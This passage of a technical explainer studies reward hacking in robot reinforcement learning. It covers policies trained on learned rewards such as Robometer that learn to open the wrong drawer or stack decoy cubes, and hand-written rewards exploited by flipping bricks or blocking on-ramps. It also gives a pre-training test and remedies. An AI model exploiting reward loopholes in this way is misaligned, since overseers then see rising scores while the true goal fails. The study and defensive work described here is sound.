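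*Correlated Proxies* gives a condition that rules this out. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards, and let σ_L and σ_T be their standard deviations, all measured on the starting policy's behavior. For any policy that does nothing the starting policy never does,

(gain in true reward)/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in learned reward)/σ_L − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the starting policy's. Calculating it here means squaring each behavior's new share, dividing by its old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1.

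For a policy that always hides the object, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The gain in learned reward is 1.20 standard deviations, but the square-root term is 2.18, so the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement. A policy that grasps the object 90% of the time, misses 9% and hides it 1% has a χ² of only 0.65. The bound then guarantees that success rises by at least 32 percentage points, and the actual rise is 40 points.

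An engineer can't calculate the bound exactly without knowing the true reward, but the bound shows why accuracy on old data isn't enough. Two studies of language models reach similar conclusions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds that a reward model's error can grow sharply when the policy moves to regions that were rare in the model's training data. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), more labels reduce the reward's error on the data they cover, but the factor for poor coverage can be arbitrarily large.

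*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for language-model rewards, treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on examples like those used in training predicted training results much better than accuracy on a general benchmark. For a robot, the closest available examples are rollouts from the policy that the engineer is about to train.

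### More successes and more wrong drawers

*CriticHack* found that a policy trained on the reward model Robometer learned a bad habit, even though Robometer passed the two checks an engineer would normally make. It scored successes above failures, and the success rate rose during training.

The robot had to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer started partly open. Luo and colleagues counted a rollout as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They counted a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer fell short of that and the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Robometer was given eight images from each rollout, and its estimate of success at the last image was the reward. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and the result was tested on 512 more.

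The table shows the changes from the starting rates of 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-drawer failures, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

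All five training runs with Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures, as did three more runs on a second machine. RoboReward had the same effect, so the problem isn't limited to one model. The published recipe adds a reward for progress and ends an attempt when Robometer's estimate of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment, that rule ended 89% of wrong-drawer attempts but only 73% of successful ones.

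The policies behaved similarly on a physical arm, with no further training. In 40 trials each, the three policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times, and the three trained on completion did so 3 to 5 times. The success rate rose from 10.8% for the starting policy to 17.5% for the Robometer policies and 20.0% for the completion policies.

Robometer's accuracy also looked good. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But only 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, and most of the rest made little progress and were easy to recognize. Splitting the figure by type of failure gives

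0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Robometer ranked a success above an ordinary failure 91.4% of the time, but it ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored rollouts with a different instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all the scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's scores evidently reflected the instruction to open a drawer, but not which drawer it specified.

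### Which outcomes grow

Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes, so it may seem odd that training increased them. The explanation comes from a standard formula for training with a penalty on change. Suppose training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, π the new one, and KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's rollouts. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one.

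To find the best π, set the derivative with respect to the probability of each rollout to zero, with a constant λ to make the probabilities add up to 1:

r − β[log(π/π₀) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for π shows that each rollout's new probability is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Adding up all the rollouts with the same outcome c gives

p(c) ∝ p₀(c) × mean of exp(r/β)

where p₀(c) is the outcome's starting share and the mean covers the starting rollouts with that outcome. Here is the calculation for the drawer with β = 1, using each outcome's average reward in place of the individual rewards:

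| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | exp(reward) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.823 | 58% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, and the other failures become less common. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average of all the rollouts, which was 0.32 here. Wrong-drawer failures had a mean reward of 0.61, far above that average, so they become more common whether or not they score higher than successes.

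Using class means is a simplification, because the mean of exp(r/β) is at least as large as exp(mean r/β). The difference matters more when β is small, because a few very high scores then dominate. Luo and colleagues used the individual scores instead, and chose β so that the predicted gain in reward matched the gain seen in training. Over eight runs, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. The measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

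Stronger optimization can also lower the success rate. On a second drawer layout, with a different starting policy, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues tried a restricted form of training on this layout that could only choose which of 24 fixed random noise patterns to feed the policy. In one run, training concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, and successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

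The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviors occur, while real training can produce new ones. Real training also updates one network for all situations, so what it learns in one affects the others. In language models, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that this sharing can either increase or suppress the exploitation of false positives. The formula is therefore better at predicting which outcomes will become more common than at predicting the size of the increase.

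### Predicting the result on a second task

Luo and colleagues wrote down predictions for another task before training, because explaining a result after seeing it is easier than predicting it. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position instead of its color, so stacking the decoy was the main alternative to stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes.

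Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions. When a decoy of nearly the same red was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55.

| Placement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | no increase | 18% → 0% |
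| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | no increase | 18% → 0% |

The last and least obvious prediction was that training with both the blue and the near-red decoy would remove the error even when the decoy was near-red. It did, because the policy chose much the same position whatever the decoy's color, so its choice depended on Robometer's average scores over both colors. Robometer distinguished a blue cube from a red one fairly well, so those averages favored the target's position.

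The result depends on choosing the right comparison. In the second placement, wrong stacks scored about 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts. An engineer who compared them with all rollouts, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly expected an increase.

The rule gave the right direction in nine sets of training runs, including the drawer experiments and the repair described below, and seven of these results were predicted in advance. The runs cover only two tasks and one kind of mistake, acting on the wrong object, so they provide little evidence about failures such as rough handling. Still, correct advance predictions are much stronger evidence than a good fit to past results.

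### A test before training and checks during it

The test takes one round of evaluation:

1. Run the starting policy, from the same range of starting conditions that training will use.
2. Label every outcome, separating the failures by type. A simulator can do this from its record of the objects, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score every rollout with the reward.
4. Compare the mean score of each type of failure with the mean for the rollouts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, expect training to increase it.
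5. During training, keep labeling new rollouts without using the reward, and track each type of failure separately.

Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 rollouts for the test, compared with the 5,040 in a training run. On the physical arm, Robometer's scores for the starting policy averaged 0.10 overall but 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, so 120 labeled videos would have been enough to show that it scored this failure too highly.

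Rare failures are harder to catch. If a failure occurs in 1% of rollouts, there is a 30% chance that none of 120 rollouts will contain it (0.99¹²⁰), and under 1% that none of 512 will. A failure that the starting policy never produces can't appear in any of its rollouts. The fifth step is therefore essential, because a hand that learns to block the camera might not have done so before training.

A random sample is best for measuring how often each failure occurs. A hundred labels per check would be barely enough to notice a rise from 14% to 25%. It also makes sense to watch the highest-scoring rollouts, as Singh and colleagues did with images, because exploitation is most likely to appear there. Those rollouts are a biased sample, so they can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

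### What to do when the test fails

#### Training more gently

The bound in *Correlated Proxies* suggests penalizing the policy for moving too far from its starting behavior. In one experiment, a few autonomous cars influenced the flow of human drivers in simulated traffic. The true objective was a short total travel time, but the reward was average speed. Training on this reward alone taught the cars to block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move faster, and the score on the true objective fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With a χ² penalty, the score instead rose to −1,150, close to the −930 reached by training on the true objective.

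The penalty has to cover the situations the policy gets into as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time can push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone did not improve on the starting policy there, while one that covered the resulting situations did. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it requires an independent measure of the true objective.

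Gentler training doesn't solve the drawer problem, because the starting policy already often opens the wrong drawer. On the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points after a quarter of the training. The increases were 2.0 and 3.1 points after half, and 3.8 and 8.4 points by the end. Stopping early would have avoided most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures, but also most of the gain in success.

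#### Hard negatives

A more direct remedy is to train the reward model on the failures it gets wrong. For the drawer, Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the same action on a different object. RoboReward was already trained on successful videos paired with false instructions, yet it still rewarded the wrong drawer, so the examples probably have to match the particular error quite closely.

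Tian and colleagues tested several ways of giving GPT-5 examples of failure when it scored robot videos. They measured how often its scores ranked two attempts in the same order as human evaluators did. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and placing objects. For pouring and using tools, the model also needed examples with a score at every moment, which improved accuracy by about 10%. They didn't train a policy on the improved scores, so it is unclear how much exploitation the better scores would prevent.

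Luo and colleagues trained policies with a simple success classifier specialized for the task, which they fitted to 384 labeled rollouts, most of them from policies trained in earlier experiments. On the second drawer layout, training with this classifier raised success by 15.8 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same (−1.2 points). Training with Robometer from the same starting policy raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the two scores worked no better than using the classifier alone. If a person can label a few hundred rollouts, a small classifier for the task may be a better reward than a large general model.

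#### Fresh labels

VICE keeps its classifier up to date by adding the policy's own states to the training data as failures, and other systems ask people for new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead periodically retrains a language model's reward on existing labels, giving more weight to examples that resemble what the current policy does. This improved results on summarization and chat, but reweighting can't add examples of behavior the old policy never produced.

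New labels are probably the most dependable fix when the labeler can see the mistake. But with the deceptive grasp, the labeler needed a better view before more labels could help.

#### Ensembles

An engineer can also train several reward models and lower the reward where their scores differ, for example by subtracting a multiple of the spread. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, because a mistake they all share doesn't make their scores differ.

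On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. RoboReward's means were 0.95 and 0.79, respectively. Averaging the two models would give 0.78 and about 0.56, so wrong-drawer failures would still score well above the overall mean. Tian and colleagues make a related argument about uncertainty estimates, which is that a model trained only on successes has little basis for judging how often it would mistake a failure for a success. An ensemble is therefore more useful for deciding which rollouts to show a person than for replacing examples of failure.

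#### Re-rendering

Luo and colleagues' own repair needs a simulator but no labels. After each rollout, they return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, render the images again and give the new images to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show the drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

This reduced the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The test therefore predicted that training would not increase these failures, and the result came close to this prediction. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points and success by 14.1, about the same as with the simulator's own measure of completion. On the physical arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original images. In the stacking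 placement where Robometer had done the most harm, there were no longer any wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not fix the problem. Giving zero reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm also failed, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with that rule reduced the successes to 25 out of 512.

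But re-rendering removes the reward for moving other objects without penalizing it, which is a serious limitation. If the robot opened the right drawer and knocked over a vase, the images given to Robometer would show the vase upright. The method also requires object positions from the simulator, and an engineer who has those can often write a completion formula instead. It is most useful when the positions are known but success is hard to define.

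### Applying the test to a formula

The reweighting formula works for any reward, so all five steps of the test also apply to hand-written rewards. Scoring the rollouts is quicker with these because they take almost no time to compute. Unlike the sanity checks for driving rewards, which compare imagined trips, this test uses the policy's actual behavior.

The brick-stacking reward, for example, gave points when the brick's bottom face was raised. Most early rollouts scored low, but a robot that quickly flipped the brick could score about 32 points. If the starting rollouts included even a few flips, labeling those separately would have shown that they scored far above average.

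The remedies differ because an engineer can correct a hand-written formula directly. Fixing the brick reward means changing one line, without hard negatives or an ensemble. A formula that reads the position of the right object also needs no re-rendering.

A loophole can also depend on how the environment works. Dharna and colleagues describe a reward for the video game StarCraft II that increased with damage to enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields recharge, so the trained policies let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off the enemy.

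Monitoring during training is just as important for hand-written rewards. In the traffic experiment, the starting policy imitated human drivers, who rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Testing average speed as a reward on that policy's rollouts would probably have turned up no problem. The blocked ramps would have shown up only in an independent record of travel times during training.
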